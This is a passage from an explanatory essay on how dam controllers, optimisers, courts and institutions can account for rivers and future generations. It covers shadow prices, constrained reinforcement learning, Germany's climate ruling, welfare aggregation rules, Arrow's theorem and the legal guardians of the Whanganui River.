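| 100 | 70 / 30 | 0.6 cents | 70 / 30 |
| 60 | 30 / 30 | 1.4 cents | 60 / 0 |

In the dry month, the fixed price leaves the river with nothing, because even the last cubic metre is worth 0.8 cents to the farms. The minimum flow keeps the river alive by letting the river's implied weight more than double. In the wet month, the river does better under the fixed price.

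Supporters of limits can accept this arithmetic. The shadow price measures what it costs to keep a commitment, and keeping it at that price does not mean agreeing to break it at a higher one. The figure is still useful for comparing limits. If the minimum flow on one river costs farmers 0.6 cents per cubic metre and the minimum on a very similar river costs 6 cents, somebody should explain the difference.

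### Limits in reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning uses the same idea. The designer specifies a reward to increase and a separate cost to keep below a ceiling, d:

maximise E[r₁ + γr₂ + …] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here c is each month's shortfall below the minimum flow. A common method is to train the controller on r − λc and adjust λ during training. The program raises λ when the expected total shortfall is above the ceiling and lowers it, though never below zero, when the shortfall is under the ceiling. If training converges, λ ends up close to the limit's shadow price.

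This kind of limit applies only to a total, averaged over many possible runs. If the ceiling allows an average shortfall of 1 million cubic metres a month over twenty years, the controller could leave the river dry for eight months, killing the fish, and meet the minimum in the other 232. Some versions also discount later shortfalls, so a dry month late in the run uses up less of the allowance than one at the start.

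A designer who wants a guaranteed minimum has to apply it to every month. One way is to add a filter that blocks any release violating the limit. The filter must also account for later months, because a controller can meet this month's minimum by emptying the reservoir and then have nothing to release the next month.

The Susquehanna benchmark treats minimum flow as one objective among several rather than a fixed limit, so a policy that harms the fish can stay on the Pareto front if it produces enough power. On the second view, the designer would remove that policy before looking for the front. For the Nile, a designer could require a minimum volume behind the dams at the end of 2044, which would give some protection to people who live after the simulation stops.

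### Germany's carbon budget

A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming passes a given level. Warming rises roughly in line with total emissions so far, so every tonne emitted now leaves one tonne less for later.

In its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021*, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied this reasoning to the country's climate law of December 2019. The law required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030, and set yearly allowances until then. For the years after 2030, it only required the government to decide in 2025 on a series of falling allowances.

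The court started from estimates by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body. The IPCC had put the world's remaining budget from 2018 at 420 billion tonnes for a 67 per cent chance of staying within 1.5°C, and 1,170 billion for the same chance of staying within 2°C. The German Advisory Council on the Environment chose a limit of 1.75°C with the same probability. It calculated Germany's share from the country's 1.1 per cent of the world's population, which gave 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020. The law allowed Germany to emit a little over 6 billion of that by 2030, leaving barely enough for another year.

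Article 20a of the constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly for the sake of future generations. The court held that this includes a duty to reach climate neutrality. It measured the duty by parliament's own statutory goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. That goal implies a finite emissions budget, so generous allowances today make harsh restrictions legally necessary later.

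Nearly everything people do still causes emissions, directly or indirectly, so those restrictions would affect almost every freedom that the constitution protects. The court concluded that parliament had to justify this effect now, while it could still change course. One generation must not "consume large portions of the CO2 budget" while bearing little of the effort if this leaves later generations with drastic cuts and serious losses of freedom. Early notice can soften those losses. If the transport sector knows years ahead that its allowance will shrink, companies can develop alternatives and people can choose jobs that need less travel.

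The judges held unanimously that the law was unconstitutional, but only because it lacked adequate rules for the years after 2030. They gave parliament until 31 December 2022 to supply them and left the 55 per cent target and the allowances in force. They did not find that the law broke the duty to protect the climate, because the budget was too uncertain. The IPCC's estimate could be wrong by 400 billion tonnes in either direction because of doubts about how the climate responds to emissions. At a 1.1 per cent share, an error of that size would change Germany's budget by 4.4 billion tonnes.

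Parliament also had to set the later allowances itself or give the government detailed criteria for them, because lawmaking brings the choice into public debate. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), a press release on the decision, adds that a single new plan in 2025 was not enough. The law had to state at least how often further plans would follow. Within months, Parliament amended the law, raising the 2030 target to 65 per cent and moving the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

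Most of the absent parties in the case did not win. The court held that people not yet born have no fundamental rights in the present, although the state has a general duty to protect them. Two environmental associations lacked legal standing to sue as "advocates of nature". Complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal also lost, because German restrictions after 2030 would not limit their freedom. The court left open whether Germany has a duty to protect them from climate change, but found that Germany would not have broken such a duty.

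The successful complainants were living people in Germany, some of them children, defending their own future freedom. People born later benefit mainly because they will depend on the same budget.

The court also said that climate protection does not take absolute precedence over other constitutional interests, but that it carries more weight against them as climate change gets worse. That is closer to the rising shadow price in the dry month than to a limit that nobody may ever cross.

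### The International Court of Justice in 2025

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. It described equity between generations as the idea that present generations are "trustees of humanity" who should pass on dignified living conditions. States need to take the interests of future generations into account when they make and carry out climate policies.

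However, the court treated this equity as a guide to interpreting existing law, and said it could not displace that law or exceed its limits. *Equity in the International Court of Justice's Climate Change Advisory Opinion*, in the Cambridge International Law Journal, notes that the court did not regard its equity principles as obligations in themselves. Fry, Tuvalu's ambassador for climate change and environment, reads the opinion as a clear sign that states are legally obliged to apply the principle.

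The court's wording supports the narrower reading, though the practical difference may be small. States already have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, and the court said the standard of care is stringent. The interests of future people now help determine what that duty requires. But a state can meet the duty by doing everything it reasonably can, even if the harm still occurs. The principle of equity between generations also gives no figure a designer could use as a cap.

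### Who sets the limit

Science alone cannot supply that figure. The German budget depended on a temperature, a probability and a rule for sharing emissions between countries, and the Constitutional Court acknowledged that other sharing rules were possible. The calculation at the dam takes the river's 30 million cubic metres as given, so whoever chose that number instead of 20 or 40 had already weighed the villages against the farms.

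Supporters can reply that a limit at least makes this judgement visible. For this reason, the German judges wanted parliament to make the choice, and they held it to its own climate goal until it openly adopted another.

A harder objection is that, on this view, which rights exist may depend partly on cost. *Climate Change, Fundamental Interests, and Global Justice* points out that Caney concedes this much: if preventing dangerous climate change cost too much, people's interest in avoiding it might not be fundamental enough to impose duties on others. Caney cites an estimate of less than 3 per cent of world income in 2030, which seems affordable. Even so, a view that made rights depend on cost would start to look like cost-benefit analysis.

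People should probably weigh the burdens of a right when they decide whether to recognise it, but not each time someone could gain by breaking it. Düvel and Schmidt similarly require protection to be feasible and proportionate, but do not let ordinary economic gains override a basic right.

A limit that is hard to change also binds the voters of 2040, who had no say in it. Düvel and Schmidt compare such limits to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, but admit that here one generation also binds the next. They think a grave threat to basic rights can justify a small loss of self-government, and that other cases will be harder to decide.

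### When two limits conflict

Suppose a drought leaves only 40 million cubic metres in the reservoir. The river needs its 30 million, and a town that takes its drinking water from the same reservoir needs 20 million. No release can satisfy both limits. A standard solver will return "infeasible", but the operator still has to decide how far to open the gates.

The designer could rank the limits. If the town comes first, it gets its full 20 million and the river gets the other 20. Another option is to allow shortfalls but penalise them:

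minimise 4s₁² + s₂² subject to s₁ + s₂ = 10

Here s₁ is the town's shortfall and s₂ is the river's. The solution leaves the town 2 million short and the river 8 million short. The 4 is a weight, so this approach still needs weights when the limits conflict.

The strong sufficiency view offers some guidance here. Among people below the threshold, Meyer and Roser give more weight to helping those who are worse off, and they also count the number of people and the size of the benefit. This is still weighing, but it excludes ordinary farm profits. Under the first view, a valuable enough crop could justify taking water from both the town and the river. An operator who accepts the second view would at least cut off the farms before going below either minimum, and could publish the order of cuts before a drought begins.

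### Risk

Almost any way of running a dam carries some chance of breaking a limit, so a ban on all risk would leave the operator with no permitted choice. Designers often set a maximum probability of a breach instead. But if the river has a 1 per cent chance of falling below its minimum each month, and the months are independent, the chance of at least one breach in twenty years is 91 per cent. Keeping the twenty-year risk to 5 per cent would require a monthly risk of about 1 in 4,700.

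The carbon budget has the same feature. It gives a 67 per cent chance of staying within 1.75°C, so a world that kept strictly to it could still pass that limit. Rights do not settle how much risk is acceptable, and philosophers still debate how to judge actions that only might violate them. The Constitutional Court ruled that lawmakers must take reliable signs of serious or irreversible harm into account even when the science is uncertain. That is a good reason to leave a margin, but it does not determine how large the margin should be.

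### Why the optimiser uses up the allowance

When more water always brings more reward, the best permitted policy takes everything the limit allows. In the normal month at the dam, the river got exactly 30 million cubic metres. In the wet month it got 40 million, but only because the farms had no use for more. German lawmakers did much the same without an optimiser when they allowed about nine-tenths of the budget to be used by 2030.

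Aiming exactly for the limit leaves no room for forecast errors. If the operator aims for a flow of 30 million and the forecasts are equally likely to be too high or too low, the river will fall short about half the time. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 million, aiming for 35 million would cut the chance of a shortfall to about 5 per cent, but would cost the farms another 32,500 dollars in the normal month.

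An optimiser can also use most of a multi-year budget early. A schedule of yearly limits prevents this, and the German order required parliament to plan for something similar.

Neither a margin nor a schedule gives the optimiser a reason to leave more than the minimum. To get more, the designer has to assign a value to water above the minimum. With both a minimum flow of 30 million cubic metres and a price of 0.6 cents for river water, the optimiser would leave 70 million in the river in the wet month and 30 million in each of the other two. Meyer and Roser's view allows this, since benefits to people above the threshold still count. But the designer then has to defend a price as well as a limit.

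## Third view: combine interests by a fair rule

A limit protects a river's flow only up to the set minimum, and simply adding up everyone's interests can let the river run dry. Supporters of the third view want a formula in which everyone always counts and those doing badly count for more. Economists use the term social welfare function for any formula that ranks outcomes by everyone's welfare levels.

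Distributional weights already do this to some extent, but they depend on income, and a fishing village can be badly off in ways that its income doesn't show. A rule based on welfare also works in cases that are difficult for the second view, such as when a drought makes two minimums impossible to meet or a wet year lifts everyone above them.

### Four rules and three plans

Suppose a dam operator must choose among three plans. For each plan, the table gives the average welfare of the farmers, the townspeople downstream and the people who will live in the valley later, on a scale where equal numbers mean equally good lives.

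| Plan | Farmers | Town | Later residents | Sum | Product | Lowest score | Rank-weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 18,000 | 10 | 200 |
| Y | 40 | 30 | 25 | 95 | 30,000 | 25 | 255 |
| Z | 30 | 30 | 28 | 88 | 25,200 | 28 | 260 |

Adding up the scores favours X, because the farmers gain more than the later residents lose.

Multiplying the two groups' welfare favours Y. The result is called the Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash, who proposed a version of it in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems. Whether the product rises or falls depends on proportional changes in welfare. Moving from X to Y reduces the farmers' welfare by a third but multiplies that of the later residents by 2.5. Moving from Y to Z reduces the farmers' welfare by another quarter and raises that of the later residents by only 12 per cent, so the product falls.

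Maximin ranks the plans by the score of the worst-off party, which puts Z first. The philosopher John Rawls made the idea famous by arguing that inequalities are fair only if they benefit the worst off. Choosing Z over Y means the farmers lose 10 points so that the later residents can gain 3. Maximin would still require this if the later residents gained only a hundredth of a point, which seems too strict. And if future people will be richer than we are, then we are the worst-off generation, and maximin implies that we should save nothing for them.

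Gini-type weighting is less extreme. The designer sorts the parties from worst off to best off and gives each a weight according to its rank. The last column of the table uses weights of 5, 3 and 1, which make the total proportional to average welfare multiplied by (1 − G), where G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone is equal. Z wins narrowly, but with weights of 3, 2 and 1, Y would win by 175 to 174.

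Somebody therefore has to choose the weights as well as the rule. Baum and Slavkovik (2025; a different Baum) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that these are moral choices.

A practical advantage of ranking plans by the product is that multiplying all of one party's scores by the same number does not change the order. The maximums that the designer supplies in the Nile toolkit would therefore not affect the ranking, although they do affect each party's influence on a sum.

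However, the product depends on where each party's scale starts. If the later residents' zero were lowered by more than 20 points, raising all their scores by the same amount, maximising the product would lead to X instead of Y. In bargaining, the zero is what each side would get if the talks failed, and countries that share a river have such a fallback. *Multi-Objective Optimal Allocation of Water Resources Based on the NSGA-2 Algorithm*, a study of China's Huaihe basin, mentions a 2020 model that applied Nash bargaining to China, Thailand and Myanmar on the Lancang–Mekong. People not yet born cannot walk out of talks, so the designer has to choose a zero for them.

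### What happens when the later residents are left out

If the designer leaves out the later residents, the plans become (60, 30), (40, 30) and (30, 30). X now has the highest sum, with 90 points against 70 and 60. It also has the highest product and ranks first under Gini-type weighting. The plans tie under maximin because the town gets 30 under each of them. The usual tie-break compares the next worst-off party, which also puts X first.

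Plan X leaves the later residents with 10 points. A designer who multiplied the scores to be fair, but forgot to include the later residents, would harm them as much as one who added the scores. Including people can therefore matter more than the choice of rule, but it isn't always enough, because the sum picks X even when it includes the later residents.

The size of each group matters too. The table lists the later residents as one party, but they may outnumber the farmers. If there are three of them for every farmer and every townsperson, adding up everyone's welfare gives X 120 points, Y 145 and Z 144. If there are four, Z, which is also the maximin choice, beats Y by 172 to 170. When later residents outnumber farmers, a designer who counts them as a single party gives each of them less weight than a farmer.

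### Arrow's theorem

All these rules need numbers for welfare. Asking each party only to rank the plans, as voters do, would be easier, but majority voting on rankings can fail to produce a winner. Suppose three voters rank the plans X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so every plan loses to another by two votes to one.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no cleverer method of combining rankings can avoid every such problem. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, lists the four conditions that Arrow wanted a method to meet:

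- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

With three or more options, no method that produces a consistent group ranking can meet all four.

We can avoid Arrow's result by using more information than he allowed. In the dam example, the farmers rank the plans X-Y-Z, the later residents rank them in the opposite order, and the town is indifferent. The scores also show that the farmers get 30 points under their worst plan, while the later residents get only 28 under their best. Maximin uses this comparison of levels. The sum requires comparing gains and losses, such as whether 15 points for the later residents are worth more than 20 for the farmers.

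The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring how strongly each party feels does not avoid Arrow's theorem if nobody can compare one party's scale with another's. Comparable welfare does avoid it, but only if somebody is prepared to judge that a farmer with a welfare score of 30 is better off than a person in 2150 with a score of 28. The Nash product can avoid the theorem without comparable units, but it needs a meaningful zero for each party.

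Qiu extends the theorem to decisions based on a sample, as when a company trains a language model on the preferences of human raters. When each issue has only two possible answers, a majority vote in a large enough sample comes close to the best result for the whole population. When issues have three or more, adapted versions of Arrow's conditions again cannot all be met. The majority-vote result also assumes that the sample comes from the whole population, but a sample cannot include people who have not been born yet.

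### Generations without end

There may also be no last generation of later residents. Without an end date or discounting, most sums of welfare would then be infinite. If every generation has a welfare of 1, the total is infinite, and it is still infinite if the first generation gets 2, even though the second case is clearly better.

Economists have therefore looked for a way to rank endless streams of welfare directly. The ranking should be consistent and cover every pair of streams. It should satisfy the Pareto condition, so that a stream ranks higher if some generations do better in it and none do worse. It should also treat generations equally, so that swapping the welfare of two generations does not change a stream's rank.

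A natural candidate is overtaking, which ranks one stream above another if its running total eventually pulls ahead and stays ahead by some minimum amount. This handles the case above, but not every case. For example, it doesn't rank the streams (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, …) and (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …), because the first leads by 1 after one generation, trails by 1 after two, leads by 1 after three, and so on forever.

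Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, summarises earlier results on rankings that meet all the requirements. Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that they cannot be continuous, so tiny changes in welfare must sometimes make the ranking jump. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that such rankings exist, but Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that no formula can express one by giving each stream a score.

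The proof of this last result needs only generations that do well (1) or badly (0). All the fractions between 0 and 1 can be put in a list, and each matched to a generation. For any number p between 0 and 1, stream A(p) gives 1 to the generations whose fraction is below p and 0 to the rest. Stream B(p) is the same, except that one more generation is raised to 1. B(p) is better, so it must have a higher score, which leaves a gap between the two scores.

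If q is a larger number than p, A(q) has infinitely many more 1s than A(p), so it also scores higher than B(p), if necessary after swapping two generations. The gap for q therefore lies entirely above the gap for p. In the same way, every number between 0 and 1 has its own separate gap. Each gap contains a fraction that no other gap contains, but there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the scores cannot exist.

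This is a problem for an optimiser that maximises a number, because no reward function can treat an endless line of generations equally and also rank every improvement as better. But the result covers all conceivable streams, and a designer with a short list of policies may still be able to rank them by overtaking.

Zame then showed that nobody can explicitly describe a ranking that meets all the requirements, even one that doesn't use scores. Svensson's proof uses the Axiom of Choice, a principle of set theory that lets mathematicians assume infinitely many choices without saying how to make them. Zame proved that the weaker axioms behind almost all of economics are not enough to show that such a ranking exists. Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. So any explicit rule that treats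 generations equally and satisfies the Pareto condition must leave some pairs of streams unranked.

Greinecker and Nielsen prove in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, a correction to Zame's paper, that some perfectly fair rankings of endless streams put nearly every pair in a strict order. Zame had argued that such a ranking would be almost useless because it would treat nearly all pairs as equally good. Greinecker and Nielsen also confirm that Zame's other theorems hold, so nobody could write such a ranking into a controller.

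### Chichilnisky's criterion and other escapes

Every usable rule has to give something up. Discounting gives up equal treatment, overtaking leaves some pairs unranked, and an end date ignores everyone who lives after it. In the 1990s, the economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed a compromise between the near and the distant future:

W = θ × (u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …) + (1 − θ) × (long-run level of u)

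Here u₁ is the first generation's welfare, γ is the discount factor per generation, and θ is a number between 0 and 1. The first part is an ordinary discounted sum. The second depends only on the level that welfare approaches in the very long run. Combining them is meant to prevent either the present or the distant future from deciding the ranking alone. With only discounting, the present decides it, because once one stream is ahead, nothing after some distant date can change the result.

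Chichilnisky's criterion still doesn't treat generations equally, since swapping the welfare of the first two changes the discounted sum. It can also leave the designer without a best plan. Suppose every generation has a welfare of 30, and one of them can build a canal that lowers its own welfare by 20 points but raises that of every later generation by 1. If γ is 0.9, the later gains are worth only 9 points when discounted to the time of building, so never building the canal gives the highest discounted sum.

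Under Chichilnisky's criterion, the canal has a further benefit because it raises the long-run level from 30 to 31. If θ is one half, building at once scores 5 points worse than never building, while waiting 30 generations scores about 0.27 points better. Waiting one more generation always raises the score, because it shrinks the discounted loss and leaves the long-run benefit unchanged. A controller that kept applying the criterion would therefore postpone the canal forever and never gain the benefit.

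*A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity* (Long, 2007) instead combines a discounted sum with the welfare of the worst-off generation. Under this rule, no generation should build the canal, because the one that did would fall to 10 points and become the worst off. The rule protects each generation from large sacrifices, but it also blocks some investments that would benefit every later generation.

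*Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* starts from a weaker equity condition. It requires only that a sacrifice by the present generation to help later ones not count as making the outcome worse overall, provided the present generation is better off than all later ones even after the sacrifice. The resulting rules discount the future when it is richer than the present, but not when it is poorer. Their drawback is that a further gain to a present generation already better off than later ones does not count as an improvement.

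A designer who wants to score endless streams also has to compromise on inequality. Alcantud, in *The impossibility of social evaluations of infinite streams with strict inequality aversion*, finds that such scoring is almost always incompatible with a strict preference for less inequality, such as always favouring a transfer from a richer generation to a poorer one.

More recent work tries to separate attitudes to time from attitudes to inequality. Economists at the University of Copenhagen stretch or shrink the time axis to reflect how much delay matters, then judge the whole distribution of welfare across generations (University of Copenhagen, 2025). This lets them apply inequality measures such as the Gini coefficient. A government could then care a great deal about inequality between generations without giving people less weight because they live later.

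### 696 electricity systems

Vågerö, Inderberg and Zeyringer (2024) tested how much the choice of fairness principle matters for Europe's electricity system in 2050. They used highRES, a model that finds the cheapest mix of power stations, storage and transmission lines for 28 countries with net-zero emissions. They then let the total cost rise by 5, 10 or 15 per cent and, within each budget, maximised or minimised one technology (solar, onshore wind, offshore wind or nuclear), either in one country or across all of them. This produced 696 systems.

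They scored every system for inequality using the Gini coefficient:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n²x̄)

Here n is the number of countries, xᵢ is country i's figure and x̄ is the average. The formula adds up the differences between all pairs of countries and scales the result. The six principles differ in what x measures:

| Principle | What should be equal across countries |
|---|---|
| Equality | Generating capacity per person |
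| Capability | Capacity relative to national income |
| Historic responsibility | Capacity relative to carbon dioxide emitted since 1900 |
| Self-sufficiency | Electricity generated relative to demand |
| Land burden | Share of available land used for generation |
| Grandfathering | Capacity relative to what the country had in 2022 |

Which system was most equal depended on the principle used. For self-sufficiency, it was the one with as much solar power as possible in Germany and a 10 per cent higher budget. For capability, it was the one with as much onshore wind as possible in Germany and a 5 per cent higher budget. The lowest Gini coefficient any system achieved ranged from 0.064 under one principle to 0.386 under another.

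A country's position can also reverse depending on the measure. Luxembourg imports about 80 per cent of its electricity, so in 2022 it was at or near the bottom on capacity and generation, but it used a large share of its available land. Norway scored high on the other measures but used very little of its land.

Vågerö and colleagues argue that minimising cost is not a neutral starting point either. The cheapest system was more unequal than the actual 2022 system on all five principles for which they could compare the two. Under land burden, for example, the inequality coefficient was 0.552 in the cheapest system and 0.483 in the actual one. Spending up to 15 per cent more could reduce inequality by 21 per cent under capability and 14 per cent under land burden.

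The 696 systems are extreme cases, and some include power stations that would never run, so the fairest of them may be far from the fairest possible system. The Gini coefficient measures only how evenly countries share something, so it would stay the same if every country lost half its capacity. Capacity is also not clearly a benefit or a burden, since a wind farm brings jobs but changes the landscape.

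The principles also compare only countries. Vågerö and colleagues say they could have added a principle centred on living things or ecosystems. Historic responsibility takes account of past emissions, but none of the six principles directly counts the welfare of people who will live after 2050.

### Fairness on Lake Como

Yang, Giuliani and Castelletti (2023), in *Operationalizing equity in multipurpose water systems*, included fairness in the search itself. The operator of Lake Como, in northern Italy, has traditionally managed the lake to prevent floods and supply irrigation water. Yang and colleagues added two neglected interests, recreation and the river ecosystem downstream. Recreation suffers when the lake is too low. For the ecosystem, they measured the share of days on which the release stays close to the natural flow.

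Each of the four objectives is a reliability score between 0 and 1. The equity index is the standard deviation of the four scores divided by their average, so a lower index means a more even result. Yang and colleagues used EMODPS, the water-engineering method from the Nile benchmark, to search for policies under four different lists of objectives. They then counted the policies that scored above 0.85 for every interest.

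| Objectives in the search | Policies above 0.85 on all four interests | Share of all policies found |
|---|---|---|
| Floods and irrigation | 0 | 0% |
| Floods, irrigation and the equity index | 47 | 15.8% |
| All four interests | 30 | 4.3% |
| All four interests and the equity index | 49 | 6.1% |

The rise from 0 to 47 comes partly from standing, because the index includes recreation and the river even when they have no objectives of their own. Including them directly raises the number from 0 in the first search to 30 in the third. Adding the fairness measure then raises it to 49.

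Some of those 19 extra policies may not be real improvements. Suppose one policy scores 0.88 on everything, and another differs only in scoring 0.99 on floods. The second is better for one interest and worse for none, but a search that includes the equity index still keeps the first, because its more even scores give it a lower, and therefore better, index. Yang and colleagues found that low index values came mainly from more even scores, and much less from a higher average.

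The second search also found policies that were better for the river than any from the third, even though only the third optimised for the river directly. A perfect search could not produce this result, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of handling more objectives. When they removed recreation from the third search, it did better for the river than the second. Combining neglected interests into one index may therefore help when a search algorithm handles many objectives poorly, as the general-purpose algorithms did on the Susquehanna.

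But the index can hide a choice about whose interests matter most. Suppose the flood control score can range from 0.7 to 1 and the river score from 0.6 to 0.9. If both score 0.85, they look equal, but the river is 83 per cent of the way up its range and flood control only 50 per cent. When Yang and colleagues rescaled the scores to correct for this, the fairest policies tended to be better for flood control and worse for the river. They recommend designing the index with the people affected, which is possible for irrigators and sailors but not for the river ecosystem.

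*From Regional Disputes to Global Solutions* (2025) uses a simpler formula to divide the Krishna river between four Indian states, giving 41 per cent to Karnataka, 28 to Maharashtra, 17 to Telangana and 14 to Andhra Pradesh. The formula is based mainly on drainage area, natural runoff, population, farmland and water quality. The study presents its method as one that measures fairness and sustainability for future generations, but none of these five factors directly measures how much water will be left for them.

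### Treating an AI system as a voting rule

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose a way to check whether an AI system responds fairly to the people it affects. They describe the system as a function:

f(situation, P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ) = decision

Each P is what one affected party says it wants, and n is the number of parties. Developers can then test the system against the conditions theorists use to judge voting rules. They can count how often the system fails a condition, so they don't need to prove that it always meets it.

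One condition, participation, requires that nobody does worse by stating their preferences. To test it on a dam controller, developers could simulate many months with and without the town's stated preferences, and count how often the town would have preferred the result that left its preferences out. Another test compares the system's decision with the one it would have made if it had ignored everybody. If all the parties prefer the second decision, asking them has made things worse.

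Some familiar conditions are less useful here. Anonymity requires a system to treat all parties alike, but a system that ignores everyone meets this requirement. Anonymity also rules out giving more weight to the parties a decision affects most.

Bachmann and colleagues also consider fairness over time. A controller might have a good reason each month for leaving the same irrigation district short, but the district would still have a fair complaint after ten years. One standard they discuss is proportionality, under which a group that makes up a fifth of those affected should be able to influence at least a fifth of the decisions. This is sensible for irrigation districts, but if every future person counts as affected, living people might be such a small minority that proportionality would guarantee them almost no influence.

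Bachmann and colleagues have not yet tried the model on a real system, and they leave open who the affected parties are and how much weight each should get. They suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could represent members of the public who lack the expertise to take part. The same tests could work for later residents or a wetland, but somebody would first have to write down a P for each.

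## Fourth view: appoint someone to speak for the absent

Supporters of the fourth view think each absent party, such as later residents or a wetland, should have an appointed stand-in to speak for it in the decision procedure, as well as being counted in the formula. Inclusion in the formula isn't enough for them because people choose its numbers and can later change them. When the US government went back to higher discount rates in 2025, people alive in 2100 lost most of their weight in its calculations, and no national office had the job of objecting for them.

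### Why a number may not be enough

Many democratic theorists accept some version of the all-affected principle. In Ekeli's version (*Constitutional Experiments*, 2009), people should be able to influence, or have someone represent them in, any binding decision that seriously affects their living conditions and prospects. Applied strictly, the principle would give almost everyone a say in almost everything. Ekeli therefore treats it as a guide to reform that other considerations can outweigh, and gives it the most weight when basic interests are at stake and the people affected are vulnerable. Future people fit that description better than foreigners do, since foreigners have governments that can protest.

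Ojanen (2019) argues in *Climate crisis, intergenerational domination and representation of future generations* that future people have a complaint even if we treat them well. A tenant whose landlord can evict her at any time is insecure, however kind the landlord is. Future people are insecure in the same way, because the living can set a low discount rate now and raise it next year.

A stand-in cannot remove that power, because living people appoint the stand-in too, but the stand-in can make them explain their choices. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 1996 that people who expect to defend a choice in public ask themselves beforehand, "How would I justify this to X?" Nobody has to justify a choice to a river or to someone born in 2150 unless a living person asks on their behalf. A stand-in can also notice that a floodplain is missing from the objectives, which the formula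 cannot detect.

### Delegates and trustees

A delegate follows the wishes of the people they represent, while a trustee judges what is in those people's interests. Suppose farmers around Lake Victoria sent a delegate to talks on the Nile. If the farmers wanted more irrigation, the delegate would have to argue for it, even while thinking it would ruin the farmers' soil. A trustee who thought the same could argue against it.

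Only the trustee model works for people who do not yet exist, because they cannot give instructions or correct a representative who misunderstands them. A representative who tries to follow the wishes that future people *would* have must first work out what those wishes are, and so acts as a trustee. Language models that speak for a river and people who role-play future citizens are trustees for the same reason.

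Trustees have a lot of freedom, so a clear brief helps. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006. According to Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, the first commissioner aimed to leave future people the widest possible range of choices, and did not try to determine what they would want. At a dam, this aim would favour keeping a fish species alive over a slightly larger harvest, because a later generation can plant more crops but cannot bring back the fish. It helps less in deciding how much water to store, since every extra cubic metre keeps some option open.

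### Guardians, seats and delays

The American lawyer Christopher Stone proposed guardians for natural objects in a 1972 article, *Should Trees Have Standing?* If a factory pollutes a river, a fisherman downstream can sue for his lost catch, but he can also accept a payment and let the pollution continue. Stone wanted courts to appoint a guardian for the river, as they do for people who cannot manage their own affairs. The guardian could sue in the river's name, the court would count the damage to the river itself, and any money would go towards restoring it.

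Other proposals would change parliaments. Andrew Dobson, a British political theorist, suggested in 1996 that some seats should go to representatives of future generations, with the same powers as other members. Only environmental groups could stand for these seats or vote for them. Dobson assumed that environmentalists care about future people, know something about the threats to them, and would therefore vote out a representative who neglected the job.

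Ekeli (2016), in *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations*, objects that this settles in advance who speaks for the future. Other people care about the future too, and environmentalists have no special expertise on pensions or public debt, which also affect later generations. Ekeli would instead let any third of the ordinary members of parliament act against a bill that they believed could seriously harm future people. They could delay it until after the next election or demand a referendum, held one to two years later.

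The minority would first have to present a plausible case that the bill is harmful. Its supporters would then have to prove otherwise, and a constitutional court would settle disputes. The majority could still pass the bill eventually, but ministers would have a reason to address the minority's concerns before introducing it, to avoid a delay.

Ekeli admits that the rule fails if short-sighted members hold more than two-thirds of the seats. It also works only against new laws. Much of the harm to future people comes from the failure to pass laws, such as an emissions cap, and a minority cannot use a power of delay to pass one.

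### The Whanganui River

Māori tribes, or iwi, along the Whanganui River in New Zealand's North Island had long-standing claims against the Crown, some of them about the diversion of the river's headwaters for hydroelectricity, as New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill* records. The *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* settled those claims and made the river, together with its tributaries and connected lakes and wetlands, a legal person called Te Awa Tupua.

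Two guardians act for the river. The iwi nominate one, and the environment minister nominates the other on behalf of the Crown. The two sides jointly appoint both guardians for renewable three-year terms and must agree before removing either. Scoop's *First Te Pou Tupua appointed* (2017) names the first pair as Turama Hawira and Dame Tariana Turia, a former government minister.

The guardians are trustees who must by law act in the river's interests and follow four stated values, including "I am the River and the River is me". They must also report to the iwi and publish a yearly account of their work, and the Auditor-General audits them.

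The guardians act as landowner for most of the riverbed that the Crown used to own, and can take part in official processes that affect the river. They also run a fund for the river's health, to which the Crown contributed 30 million New Zealand dollars. An advisory group makes recommendations on grants, but the guardians make the final decisions. The nominators set the guardians' fees.

Officials who write regional plans must "recognise and provide for" the river's legal status and its four values, and state how they have done so. Normally, if someone affected by a project agrees to it in writing, the authority ignores the project's effects on that person. But it must consider the effects on the river even if a guardian has agreed to the project, which protects the river from a careless or disloyal guardian.

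The guardians have much less power over the water itself. Nobody needs their consent to take, dam or divert it, though a planning authority may decide to treat them as an affected party. The settlement also left existing water permits in force, so the hydroelectric diversion could continue. Genesis Energy, which runs the diversion, appoints one member of the group of up to 17 that writes the river's strategy.

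The guardians therefore clearly control only decisions about grants and the riverbed. There is no well-known case of them changing how much water someone takes. If a power company adopted new software to control its diversions, the guardians could object but not stop it.

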